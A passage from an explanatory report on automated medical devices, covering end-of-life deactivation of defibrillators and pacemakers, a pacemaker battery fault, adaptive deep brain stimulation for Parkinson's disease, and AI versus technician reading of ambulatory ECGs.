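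A hypothetical example shows how a defibrillator can prevent sudden deaths without saving many lives. Without a defibrillator, 20 of 100 patients aged 60 die within five years, eight of them suddenly from a fast heart rhythm. A device that halves the sudden deaths prevents four, and nearly all of those four patients are still alive after five years. Among 100 patients aged 85, 60 die without a defibrillator, again eight of them suddenly. The device prevents four sudden deaths here too, but about two of those patients die of something else within the five years, so total deaths fall only from 60 to about 58.

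Age alone is a poor reason to withhold a defibrillator, since a robust 82-year-old may have many years to gain. *JCS/JHRS 2024 Guideline Focused Update on Management of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, from Japan, recommends assessing frailty, dementia and the risk of dying from other causes before implanting a defibrillator for primary prevention in an older patient. The patient's view of sudden death matters too, because some people would accept any treatment that prevents it, while others fear a slow decline more.

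### Shocks in the last days of life

A dying heart often produces the fast rhythms that defibrillators treat, and the device cannot detect that the patient is dying. In Sweden, researchers removed defibrillators from patients who had died and read the devices' memories. *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* (al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35% of these patients had a dangerous fast rhythm in their last hour. Most had received the device after an earlier episode, so the figure is probably lower among patients who received one for primary prevention, before any episode.

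Estimates of how many patients receive shocks near death vary with who is counted. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning* reports shocks in the last 24 hours for up to 33% of patients who did not die suddenly and whose device was still active. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* cites a Dutch study in which 9% had shocks in their last month, but 42% of all the patients in that study had had the device deactivated. The shocks are painful and distress relatives. One family member described a defibrillator that fired 12 times in a night, then started again the day after staff adjusted it and sent the patient home.

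Clinicians can switch off a defibrillator's shocks and leave pacing on, using a programmer, a computer that communicates with the device. Al Jaff and colleagues examined how often clinicians did this among 1,606 defibrillator patients of a hospital in Leiden who died between 2006 and 2022. The share whose shocks were off at death rose from 7% in the first year to 59% in the last, but most of the increase came before 2015. A third of the deactivations took place on the last day of life. The records may omit some deactivations carried out at other hospitals.

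Cancer patients were more likely to have the shocks switched off than patients dying of heart failure (59% against 45%). Heart failure often worsens and then improves again, which makes it hard to recognise the final decline. If clinicians wait until they are certain that a patient is dying, many patients never get to discuss switching off the shocks. In the Leiden study, 11% of patients had an operation to replace their device during their last year of life. A depleted battery is a natural occasion for doctors and patients to discuss whether to continue the treatment, and al Jaff and colleagues suggest raising the subject about a year before a replacement.

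Doctors and patients seldom discuss deactivation before the first operation either. Al Jaff and colleagues cite a European study in which only 25% of patients knew at implantation that doctors could later turn off the shocks. In the Dutch study with the 9% figure, only 35% of the patients who died had ever discussed deactivation.

### Stopping a shock and stopping a heartbeat

The main US guidance on deactivation is the *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices* (Lampert, Hayes and colleagues, 2010). The Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body, published it with groups that included the American Geriatrics Society, and reaffirmed it in 2023. Its central principle, which applies equally to every device, is that patients with decision-making capacity may refuse any treatment or have it withdrawn, whether or not they are terminally ill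 and even if they will die as a result.

Lampert and colleagues distinguish deactivating a device from assisted suicide and euthanasia by the clinician's intention and the cause of death. The clinician intends to remove a treatment the patient no longer wants, and the patient dies of the underlying disease. Doctors readily accept this reasoning for defibrillators because stopping the shocks rarely causes immediate death and spares the patient pain.

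Switching off a pacemaker is more controversial because the effects vary widely. In sinus node disease, the heart's natural pacemaker is too slow or unreliable. As *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy* explains, this condition is not life-threatening, and pacing mainly relieves breathlessness, fatigue and faints. Switching the device off could bring these symptoms back without shortening the patient's life. In severe heart block, pacing can prevent death, and a fully dependent patient dies immediately after it stops. In a survey cited by Lampert and colleagues, about 10% of clinicians regarded switching off a dependent patient's pacemaker as a form of assisted suicide or euthanasia.

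One reason for that view is that pacing is continuous and takes place inside the body. Lampert and colleagues answer that doctors also withdraw ventilators, which work continuously, and dialysis, which may have gone on for years. They think it makes no moral difference whether a machine is inside or outside the body. The comparison with ventilators is persuasive, because patients may also die soon after doctors withdraw one. But the comparison doesn't remove the emotional difficulty, which *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* attributes to an implanted device being harder to separate from the patient than a ventilator.

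A more philosophical objection is that some treatments become part of the patient. *Is Left Ventricular Assist Device Deactivation Ethically Acceptable?* describes the ethicist Sulmasy's distinction between replacement and substitutive treatments. A transplanted kidney replaces a lost function and becomes part of the body, so removing it looks like killing, whereas dialysis only substitutes for the function. Lampert and colleagues classify pacemakers as substitutive, like dialysis, because a true replacement responds to changes in the body and needs neither an outside energy source nor an expert to control it.

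That classification is a weak basis for the conclusion because it could change as pacemakers improve. A pacemaker that speeds up when the patient walks already responds to the body to some extent, and further automation would reduce the need for an expert. It would be odd if patients lost the right to stop a pacemaker because of such improvements. The right to refuse treatment is a better basis, because it depends on what the patient wants and does not change with the technology.

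There are also good practical reasons not to deactivate pacemakers routinely in a patient's last days. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* points out that patients usually cannot feel pacing, and that the dying heart eventually stops responding to it. Pacing then seldom prolongs dying, whereas stopping it may cause breathlessness. These reasons carry less weight for somebody who may live for years in a condition they would have refused.

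European bodies have been more cautious. Their 2010 consensus statement focuses on defibrillators and reports less agreement about pacemakers. In Germany, the law on withdrawing pacemaker therapy remains unsettled. Even under the US guidance, clinicians who object to deactivating a device need not do so, but they must not abandon the patient or impose their own values, and they should involve a colleague who is willing.

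### What directives and surrogates can decide

An advance directive lets people influence these decisions after they lose capacity. US law recognises two main forms. A living will records the person's goals and the treatments they would accept or refuse. A durable power of attorney for health care names a surrogate, who then has the same right to stop a device as the patient had. The surrogate should follow any instructions in the directive. In most cases, doctors can assess capacity and act on the surrogate's decision without going to court.

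Many patients with heart devices have an advance directive, but very few directives mention the device. General wording such as "no life-prolonging treatment" leaves doctors to guess whether it covers a pacemaker. An order not to attempt resuscitation doesn't establish whether to switch off a defibrillator, because a patient may refuse chest compressions but want to keep the device active. In a more useful directive, the person would state when they would want the shocks stopped, whether they would accept a new battery, and what they would want done with a pacemaker they had come to depend on.

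Katy Butler's *What Broke My Father's Heart* (2010) describes what can happen without such a plan. Her father, Jeff, had a severe stroke at 79 and received a pacemaker for a slow heartbeat a year later, according to VoiceAmerica. He later developed dementia. About three years before the article appeared, his wife asked Butler to help her have the pacemaker turned off. Butler wrote that she and her mother "had come to long for the machine in my father's chest to fail" (quoted in Nieman Storyboard).

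Butler's parents had both signed living wills and durable powers of attorney. In an excerpt on Health Beat (2010), she writes that they still lost control of their lives, and she blames the financial incentives of cardiologists, hospitals and device makers. Their story shows that people can complete the recommended documents and still be unable to stop a device, though one family's experience isn't enough to establish how far money influences such decisions.

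Under the US consensus statement, published several years after Butler's mother made her request, the first step would be to confirm who could decide for Jeff. If he lacked capacity and had named his wife, she had the authority and would have to consider what he would have wanted. Lampert and colleagues suggest asking what the patient would tell the family to do if he could wake for 15 minutes, understand his situation fully, and then had to return to it. The question helps to separate the patient's wishes from the carer's exhaustion, which matters here because his wife's health declined along with his, according to the geriatrics blog GeriPal.

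The cardiologist would also have had to find out how much he depended on the pacemaker, because a slow heartbeat before the operation doesn't establish that he was dependent years later. If he was not, switching it off might have left him alive but weaker and more likely to faint and fall, which neither he nor his wife would have wanted. If he was fully dependent, he would have died at once, and the family and staff would have needed to prepare for that. The family could also have declined a replacement when the battery ran down, or agreed to treat only his comfort if he developed another illness.

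Some people with advanced dementia seem content in a condition they once said they would hate. Ethicists disagree about whether the earlier wish should always prevail. A pacemaker's settings reflect neither what the patient once said nor how he seems now, but a surrogate who knew him well can weigh one against the other.

The best time to discuss switching off the pacemaker was probably before the operation. Jeff had already had a major stroke, so the doctor could have asked him which further losses would make him want to stop treatment. His answer might not have changed the decision to implant the pacemaker, but it would have given his wife clearer authority later.

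### A safety mode that can stop the pacing

Patients who want their pacemaker to keep working depend on how it behaves when something goes wrong. After a serious fault, Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers switch permanently to Safety Mode, a basic form of pacing that doctors cannot reprogram. In December 2024, the company warned that some batteries had a manufacturing defect that could trigger this mode. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Boston Scientific pacemakers linked to two deaths subject of FDA safety alert* (2024) reported that about 13% of the devices built before September 2018 were at increased risk.

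According to the FDA's *Pacemaker Recall*, the pacemaker's computer restarts if a defective battery can't supply the extra power needed to send data by radio. Three restarts within 48 hours activate Safety Mode, and the only remedy is an operation to replace the device.

Safety Mode can leave dependent patients without pacing because of how it senses the heart. A pacemaker normally measures the voltage between two electrodes close together on the lead. In Safety Mode, it may instead measure between the tip of the lead and its own metal case in the chest (unipolar sensing). This wider circuit also picks up signals from the chest muscles. When the patient moves an arm, the device may count those signals as heartbeats and withhold its pulses. Someone with an adequate natural rhythm may notice nothing, but a dependent patient's heart can stop beating until the signals cease. Cardiovascular Business'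 *FDA and Boston Scientific issue urgent alert about pacemaker failures* reports that the first two patients known to have died were dependent.

Pacing at a steady rate regardless of signals would protect these patients better. But in people whose hearts still beat on their own, a badly timed pulse can set off a dangerous rhythm. No single fallback is safest for everyone, so designers should let clinicians choose one in advance for each patient and review it if the patient becomes dependent on pacing.

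In August 2025, the company released a software fix that turned off the pacemaker's wireless link if the battery deteriorated too far, to keep the device out of Safety Mode. But the software did not block every kind of wireless activity, and a magnet could make it turn off the link in patients whose batteries were sound. The company released a second update in March 2026 and advised updating every Accolade pacemaker. By 18 March, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem, up from two deaths and 832 injuries in the first recall notice. These figures are not enough to calculate an individual patient's risk, because the correction notice omits how many people had the devices and how many of the injuries were early replacement operations.

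The update can turn off the wireless link to save power, but this ends remote monitoring. The patient then appears on the clinic's list of unmonitored patients only after 14 days, and the software sends no separate alert. Checking the device in person also carries a risk, because the equipment that staff use to read the pacemaker can still trigger Safety Mode in some pacemaker-dependent patients who have no remote monitoring and three years or less of battery life left.

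The FDA advises against replacing these pacemakers before tests confirm the battery fault. If a pacemaker has already entered Safety Mode, the agency recommends immediate replacement for patients at high risk from interrupted pacing. For a frail patient with advanced dementia, doctors should first ask the surrogate whether the patient would want another operation. The surrogate could lawfully decline it under the principles Lampert and colleagues describe, but the family would need to know that pacing might fail without warning, and the care team would need a plan for the symptoms.

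## Brain stimulation that adjusts itself in Parkinson's disease

Deep brain stimulation uses hardware much like a pacemaker's. Surgeons pass thin leads into a deep brain region that helps control movement, usually the subthalamic nucleus, and connect them to a pulse generator under the skin of the chest. In Parkinson's disease, the brain loses cells that make dopamine, and patients become slow, stiff and often shaky. The drug levodopa makes up for the missing dopamine, but after some years each dose wears off before the next is due. Patients alternate between "on" time, when treatment controls their symptoms, and "off" time, when the symptoms return. Too much treatment can cause dyskinesia (involuntary writhing or jerking movements).

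Conventional stimulation delivers the same current all day, and good evidence supports it. *Five Year Outcomes from Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic* (Starr, Mogilner and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomised patients to real or sham stimulation for 12 weeks and followed them for five years. HealthDay's *Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Effective Long Term for Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that the average motor score without medication improved from 42.8 to 21.1 after one year and was 27.6 after five. But a current that suits a patient just before a dose of levodopa may be too strong an hour later. Adaptive stimulation is meant to solve this by adjusting the current automatically.

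### From a brain rhythm to a current

The leads can record as well as stimulate. In most people with Parkinson's disease, they pick up a strong rhythm in the beta band, 13 to 30 cycles a second. Beta activity is stronger when the patient is slow and stiff, and weakens when levodopa or stimulation takes effect. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is a poor guide to tremor and has only weak and inconsistent links with mood, cognition and sleep.

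Most of the research has used a system made by Medtronic. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes its two modes. In single-threshold mode, the current jumps to an upper limit within a quarter of a second when beta activity rises above a threshold, and drops to a lower limit when the activity falls below it. This is fast enough to respond to individual bursts of beta activity. In dual-threshold mode, the current rises gradually while the signal is above the upper threshold, falls gradually while it is below the lower one, and holds steady in between. By default, the current takes two and a half minutes to rise and five to fall, so it follows the effect of levodopa instead of single bursts.

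Both modes follow fixed rules and do not learn. They are simpler than the proportional-integral controllers described earlier because they respond only to whether the signal is above or below a threshold, not to how far it is from the threshold.

Clinicians choose the signal, the thresholds and the limits on the current. They set the upper limit at the strongest current that controls symptoms without side effects when the patient is off medication. The lower limit is the weakest current that controls symptoms when the patient is on medication. In earlier experiments the current could fall to zero, and symptoms sometimes came back.

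In an invented example of dual-threshold mode, a clinician sets the current limits at 2.0 and 2.5 milliamps and the beta activity thresholds at 100 and 200 in the device's units. Before the morning dose of levodopa, beta activity is 260, so the current rises to 2.5. As the drug starts to work, beta activity drops to 150 and the current stays at 2.5. When beta activity reaches 80, the current falls to 2.0.

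If the recording later weakens and the device measures only 40% of the true signal, the current falls to 2.0 overnight, when beta activity is naturally low. In the morning, the true value of 260 appears as 104, which is between the thresholds, so the current stays at 2.0 all day however stiff the patient becomes. The falsely low reading leads to too little treatment, whereas in the earlier example of a kinked arterial line it led to too much drug. The lower limit on the current determines how badly the patient is affected.

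### What ADAPT-PD compared

The main trial of the system is ADAPT-PD, which Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025) report in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*. Medtronic sponsored the trial. Ten centres in the United States, Canada and Europe enrolled 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Their average age was 62, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years, which suggests that roughly one in six was over 70.

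Only 45 of the 68 participants reached the main evaluation. Eleven had no usable recorded signal, most often because of electrical interference, and others withdrew or could not tolerate either adaptive mode. Every participant had to give written consent, so we can learn little from the trial about people who have lost the capacity to decide about their treatment.

Clinicians spent up to two months adjusting the settings. Patients who tolerated both modes then used each for 30 days at home, in random order and without knowing which was which. The rest used the one mode they tolerated. Patients kept diaries of their good "on" time, when their symptoms were under control and they had no troublesome dyskinesia. The trial's goal was for at least half of the patients to have no large loss of good time compared with continuous stimulation. The table combines the trial's main result with individual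 results from Koeglsperger and colleagues.

| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients evaluated | 35 | 40 |
| Patients without a large loss of good time | 79% | 91% |
| Patients who did better than on continuous stimulation | 13 | 22 |
| Patients who did worse | 16 | 13 |

The trial met its modest goal. A patient could lose almost two hours of good time a day and still count as a success, and the investigators chose that cut-off after the trial had begun. The percentages therefore show that most patients did not do much worse, not that they improved.

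Some of them probably did do better. In *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)* (2025), Medtronic reports an average gain of 1.3 hours of "on" time a day in dual-threshold mode. However, patients knew when they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation, and they had just received weeks of expert attention. Koeglsperger and colleagues, several of whom have received payments from Medtronic, say that clinicians often achieve similar gains by reprogramming continuous stimulation, although there are few data on this. They estimate the benefit of starting device-based treatment at three to five hours a day.

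ADAPT-PD randomised the order of two adaptive modes but did not randomise patients between adaptive and continuous stimulation, although the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Initiative Research Leads to FDA Approval of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* calls it a randomised trial. Patients who preferred continuous stimulation after the evaluation left the study, so the ten-month follow-up covers only people who had chosen adaptive stimulation. Of 45 patients, 44 chose it, but their quality-of-life scores did not change.

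The safety results are reassuring but have the same weakness. All but one of the side effects of stimulation resolved during the adjustment phase, and the device caused no serious adverse events during follow-up. However, without a group on continuous stimulation over the same months, we cannot tell whether falls, low mood or confusion became more or less common.

A better trial would randomise patients to adaptive or continuous stimulation, with the same number of programming visits in both groups, keep them unaware of which they received, and follow them for at least a year. For older patients, it should measure falls and cognition as well as hours of good movement.

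### Approval and everyday use

The FDA approved the system on 20 February 2025 (*Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)*, 2025), and Medtronic (2025) announced the decision four days later. Citeline's *Medtronic Widens Parkinson’s aDBS Opportunity With Key US Approvals* reports that more than 40,000 people worldwide already had a compatible implant and that clinicians could turn on the new software wirelessly. These patients can therefore move from a fixed current to a self-adjusting one without an operation. This spares them the risk of surgery but also removes an obvious occasion to discuss the change, so clinicians should ask for separate consent to it.

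Two neurologists outside the trial give their views in Scientific American's *New Form of Parkinson’s Treatment Uses Real-Time Deep-Brain Stimulation*. Vibhash Sharma says it is too early to tell whether the adaptive system works better than existing ones, and Michael Okun expects many patients will not need it.

Reports from ordinary clinics are still small. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) followed eight patients in Berlin aged 42 to 74. Average well-being rose from 5.9 to 6.7 on a nine-point scale, though patients knew which kind of stimulation they were getting. Six chose to keep the adaptive mode, including all four who were 66 or older. This is encouraging, but four patients are too few to show that age makes no difference.

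Setup took a lot of work. Patients needed about eight programming visits on average, and a 68-year-old woman needed 13. One man gave up because the visits were too burdensome for the small benefit he expected. At the first follow-up visit, the current was stuck at its upper or lower limit in six of the 16 brain hemispheres, and clinicians had to change the thresholds. The lower limit was also too low in half the patients.

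Busch and colleagues also describe how the loop can reinforce its own error. Dyskinesia shakes the leads, and the device may count the resulting electrical noise as beta activity. The current then rises, which can worsen the dyskinesia and produce more noise. In the 68-year-old, even walking raised the reading. Her clinicians took the signal from the other side of her brain, lowered the upper limit, and made the device wait longer before reacting.

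*At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a blinded comparison at home in only one man, who was in his sixties. He had four weeks of adaptive stimulation on one side of the brain, then four weeks of continuous stimulation. Clinicians gave him similar motor scores in both periods. He did slightly better on a daily finger-tapping task with adaptive stimulation, but with one patient and one change of treatment, the difference could be due to chance or to gradual worsening of the disease.

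*The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (Tomorrow Edition, September 2026) is a patient's account of the failure in the invented example above. Benjamin, a long-standing advocate of the technology, writes that his current kept falling to its lowest setting when the device could not detect enough beta activity. That setting worked for sleep but not during the day. His speech became more slurred, he shuffled and froze more often, and he fell several times. Unlike with continuous stimulation, he could not make small adjustments himself, so each change required an appointment. He eventually went back to continuous stimulation.

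One account cannot show how common this failure is, and Benjamin includes a comment from the neurologist Alfonso Fasano that adaptive systems can do more than detect beta activity. The failure still matters for older patients because a fall at 80 is more likely to break a hip. Benjamin noticed the change and knew what to do about it, but a patient with dementia might not. A device could alert the clinic when the current has stayed at its lower limit for several waking hours.

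Walking is also the symptom that beta-based stimulation seems to help least. The other Berlin patient who went back to continuous stimulation did so because of persistent trouble walking. A participant in *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease* was satisfied with beta-based stimulation overall but still had difficulty walking. New Atlas' *Brain pacemaker could help Parkinson's patients walk again* describes another approach, in which the stimulator detects which leg is swinging forward and adjusts the current within a fraction of a second. Patients walked more evenly and reported fewer falls, but there were only five of them, and the system needed research electrodes that ordinary patients do not have.

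### What the patient can change

In ADAPT-PD, patients could pause the adaptive mode at any time and return to their previous continuous settings. This override is well designed because it leaves patients with a treatment that has already worked for them, whereas switching the stimulator off could bring back severe stiffness within hours. It still depends on the patient recognising that something is wrong and being able to use the controls.

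Benjamin argues that patients should be able to adjust the range of currents themselves. This seems reasonable for patients who understand the device, as long as they stay within a wider range that a clinician has tested. For example, a patient could raise the lower limit from 2.0 to 2.2 milliamps before going out, and the device could return to the clinic's setting overnight. The clinic should still decide the highest current, because stimulation that improves movement can also affect speech, balance or mood.

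### When memory or mood changes

A woman might receive a stimulator at 64 and develop dementia at 75. The controller would still respond to beta activity, but it could not detect that she has stopped reporting her symptoms, is missing doses of levodopa or has forgotten how to return to continuous mode. Her clinicians rely on patients to say when they feel stiff or restless, so they would also lose the information they need to check the thresholds.

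Her family or care staff would have to take over that role. They would need to know how to return the device to continuous mode, which signs mean they should, and whom to call. If nobody can do this reliably, a fixed current may be safer even if it controls movement slightly less well, because staff can learn what to expect from it. Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend continuous stimulation as the default when the brain signal is unreliable. Clinicians could apply the same rule when nobody can reliably supervise the device.

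Stimulation may later help her too little to justify another battery operation. *Risk‐Benefit Considerations in Deep Brain Stimulation Discontinuation for Late‐Stage Parkinson's Disease* describes 25 patients who stopped at this point, at an average age of 74 and after almost 11 years of stimulation. They stopped because a clinician recommended it, because the patient and family wanted it, or both. Fifteen then managed for a year on tablets alone. The other ten needed another advanced treatment within the year, and six of them had their stimulator surgically replaced.

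So nearly a quarter of the patients went back to stimulation. A cautious clinic could lower the current in steps while the old battery still works, and see how the patient copes before anyone decides about surgery. Staff should first switch off adaptive mode, which would interfere with the test by raising the current again. The points about refusing or stopping a pacemaker also apply here, including the value of discussing the choice before the first operation.

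Changes in mood or impulse control are harder to detect because the patient may not regard them as a problem. Drugs for Parkinson's disease can cause compulsive gambling, spending or sexual behaviour, and stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus can cause mania. Since beta activity tracks mood poorly, the controller could raise the current to treat stiffness in a patient who is already manic, and only the upper limit on the current would stop it. At every programming visit, clinicians should therefore ask a spouse or close friend about changes in behaviour, if the patient agrees.

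The device's records can help identify the cause. It stores ten-minute averages of the brain signal and the current for up to 60 days. If a husband writes down when his wife is agitated or spending recklessly, a clinician can check whether those episodes follow increases in the current or doses of medication. With continuous stimulation, the current does not vary enough for this comparison.

Sometimes no stimulation setting relieves a patient's symptoms without serious side effects. In 2004, the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man who became manic from conventional stimulation. Drugs did not control the mania, and reducing the stimulation ended it but left him bedridden. Doctors judged that he had decision-making capacity when the stimulator was off. He chose to have it switched back on and live in a psychiatric hospital rather than be clear-headed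 but immobile in a nursing home.

An adaptive controller could not have made that choice for him, because the choice depended on how much he valued movement compared with a stable mind. The controller could also have made his capacity harder to assess by changing the current during the conversation. Before assessing capacity, clinicians should fix the stimulation at the setting that lets the patient think most clearly, and record that setting.

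### Does stimulation change who someone is?

Philosophers have discussed cases like this as evidence that stimulation can threaten identity or agency, the sense that one's actions are one's own. Adaptive systems add to the worry because they change the current without the patient deciding to, and often without the patient knowing. A patient who feels confident at a family dinner may wonder how much of that confidence comes from the device. Koeglsperger and colleagues list autonomy, informed consent and perceptions of identity among the unresolved ethical questions.

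Some interviews with patients support the concern. *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease: a distressed mind in a repaired body?* (Schüpbach et al., 2006) reports interviews with 29 patients before and after they began conventional stimulation. Movement and quality of life improved, but some patients no longer felt like themselves, and 17 of 24 couples had marital conflicts. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of the current from those of surgery, reduced medication or suddenly needing less care from a spouse.

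Frederic Gilbert and colleagues question how much evidence supports the wider debate about personality changes from deep brain stimulation (DBS). In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, they reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found many theoretical claims but few first-hand studies of patients. They argue that ethicists have relied too heavily on single cases and speculation. They don't rule out such changes, and they call for better ways to measure them.

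Their criticism is convincing about frequency, since the Dutch case shows that stimulation can dramatically alter a person's behaviour but not that it often does. People in this debate can also overlook what patients lose to the disease itself. Someone who cannot get out of a chair without help has already lost much of their ability to act on their own decisions, and stimulation may restore it.

ADAPT-PD provides a little indirect evidence on how patients experience the adaptive mode. About 45% preferred it even though they had less good "on" time than with continuous stimulation. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that they may have valued steadier symptoms or a greater sense of control, although enthusiasm for a new treatment could also explain the preference. Benjamin's complaint was more practical, that he could no longer adjust his own treatment. For most patients, clinicians can do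 more about this loss of control than about concerns over identity. They can explain when the current changes, show patients the record and make it easy to return to continuous mode.

### A nerve stimulator that controls blood pressure

Parkinson's disease can also damage the nerves that keep blood pressure up when a person stands, which leads to fainting and falls. Researchers have begun to treat such problems with spinal cord stimulators, although so far mainly in people with spinal injuries. After a high spinal injury, the brainstem can no longer signal the nerves that narrow the blood vessels, so the baroreflex stops working properly. In *Neuroprosthetic baroreflex controls haemodynamics after spinal cord injury*, Squair, Phillips and colleagues (2021) placed electrodes over the spinal cord to activate those nerves directly, and a controller adjusted the stimulation in response to measured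 blood pressure. The system worked in rats and monkeys, and the team also tested the approach in people.

In 2022, the group reported using a related system in a 48-year-old woman with multiple system atrophy, a disease that resembles Parkinson's but often causes more severe drops in blood pressure. She could not stand for long without fainting before the implant, but with it she could walk more than 250 metres. Motion sensors detected when she changed position and triggered the stimulation. The stimulation is automatic, but it isn't closed-loop control of blood pressure, because the device responds to posture without measuring whether the pressure has recovered. A later study by Phillips and colleagues (2025) included 14 people with spinal cord injuries.

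These results do not yet apply to most older people who faint on standing. Many of them have stiff arteries, take several drugs that lower blood pressure, and have high pressure when they lie down. If a stimulator mistook lying for standing, it could push that pressure even higher. A trial in older patients should therefore measure blood pressure in both positions, day and night, and count falls as well as faints.

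## Heart-rhythm monitoring with and without human readers

An ambulatory heart monitor only records and reports, unlike the controllers and stimulators in earlier sections, which act on the body. The task people delegate is reading the recording, an electrocardiogram (ECG) of the heart's electrical activity picked up by electrodes on the skin. Patients who faint or have palpitations may wear a monitor at home for days or weeks, because many abnormal rhythms come and go. Two weeks of recording contain more than a million heartbeats, far too many for a cardiologist to read.

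### From patch to physician

*Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, the protocol of a British screening trial, describes a typical process. The participant wears an adhesive patch, and the company iRhythm runs the recording through a neural network that recognises 13 abnormal rhythms. Technicians then review the network's candidate findings, and a report goes to the doctors, who do not reread the recording. Some patches store the whole recording until the patient returns them. Others transmit suspicious episodes by telemetry while the patient is still wearing them, so that staff can warn the doctor.

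A technician in this chain can reject false findings and find what the software missed. Evidence for the first task comes from ordinary hospital ECGs. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, Sahashi reports that physicians removed the label "anterior infarct" (damage from a heart attack) from 44.6% of the automated reports that contained it. That software followed fixed rules, so a learned system might need fewer corrections. Technicians can find what the software missed only if they also see the parts of the recording it did not flag.

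### Fourteen thousand recordings, read twice

The best evidence for removing the technician comes from *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2025). The study used recordings from a random sample of 14,606 US patients whose doctors had ordered monitoring between 2016 and 2019. The patients' average age was 65.5, and they wore the recorder for an average of 14 days. A total of 167 certified technicians had originally reviewed the recordings with the help of older, rule-based software. The investigators then ran the same recordings through DeepRhythmAI, a group of neural networks that had never processed them.

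To check the software's and technicians' labels, the investigators extracted 5,235 short strips, including 2,236 that one or both had labelled as critical arrhythmias. Seventeen panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, labelled the strips beat by beat without knowing how the investigators had chosen them. The investigators counted a patient's arrhythmia as missed by a method only if that method detected none of its episodes in the whole recording.

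The software missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians. If a mislabeled episode counts as detected, because a physician would still have seen it, the figures are 2.3 and 39.4. But the software produced more false findings of critical arrhythmias, 12 per 1,000 days of recording compared with 5 for the technicians. The table gives the software's result first and the technicians' second.

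| Critical arrhythmia | True cases found | Findings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% and 90.5% | 82.3% and 88.9% |
| Other fast rhythm from above the ventricles, 30 seconds or more | 97.3% and 62.9% | 70.6% and 65.8% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the ventricles), 10 seconds or more | 98.0% and 64.4% | 27.2% and 67.7% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 100% and 80.6% | 65.7% and 91.2% |
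| Complete heart block | 96.4% and 52.6% | 51.2% and 76.3% |

For every 1,000 two-week recordings, replacing the technicians with AI would reduce the number of patients with a missed critical arrhythmia by about 37 and add about 98 false findings. A physician would therefore have to reject two to three extra false findings for each extra patient found, which seems worthwhile. The technicians also had the advantage of knowing each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring. The gap widened with longer recordings, as one would expect if volume and fatigue cause human errors.

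Lund University's *AI is better than humans at analysing long-term ECG recordings* lists three Swedish research funders and discloses that Johnson has received consulting fees from Medicalgorithmics, the Polish company that makes the software. A Medicalgorithmics employee carried out the analysis with her. The steering group met without company staff, and blinding the panels gave some protection against bias, but an independent team should repeat the study.

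The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The panels saw only episodes that the software or the technicians had flagged, so neither total includes arrhythmias that both missed. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that counting them would not change which method did better, but it could change the ratio a great deal. If both methods had missed arrhythmias in another 10 patients per 1,000, the totals would be 54.3 for the technicians and 13.2 for the software, a ratio of about 4 instead of 14.

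Johnson and colleagues consider the software safe to use alone partly because more than 99% of its negative results and more than 70% of its positive results were correct. But the technicians also exceeded both figures, with 99.1% and 82.7%, despite missing almost a fifth of the critical arrhythmias. Most patients have no critical arrhythmia, so a negative result is usually correct even when the reader misses many of them. The share of critical arrhythmias missed is a better measure, and the software did clearly better on it than the technicians.

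The study tested a neural network working alone against technicians using older software. It did not also test technicians checking a neural network's findings, as they do in AMALFI, although many services need that comparison. Adding that check to DeepRhythmAI might preserve most of the gain in detection and remove many of the false findings.

The results also do not carry over to every device. The recorder in the study captured two ECG leads, but *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* notes that most authorised patches record only one. The results may not hold for older patients either. If ages were roughly normally distributed, about one patient in six was over 75, but the study reports results by sex and not by age. According to Crawford, a different program, which looks for heart attacks, was less accurate in people over 65 and in those with atrial fibrillation or a paced rhythm.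 DeepRhythmAI may not share this weakness, but its developers should report results for the very old and for people with pacemakers.

The study supports ending routine human review of every beat when this software is used with this recorder, as long as a physician examines the tracing behind each critical finding. It measured detection, but not what physicians did with the reports or how patients fared. A trial should measure both, as well as waiting times, since patients can wait months for monitoring, partly because of a shortage of technicians.

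### Alerts that never arrived

Philips, through its subsidiary Braemar, runs a telemetry service in which technicians review what the software detects. From July 2022 to July 2024, the software failed to pass some events to them, including episodes it had identified as atrial fibrillation, pauses, ventricular tachycardia or heart block, according to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*. Some of these events met the criteria for warning the doctor. The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem, and placed the correction in its most serious category. The notice does not establish how many of these patients an earlier warning would have helped.

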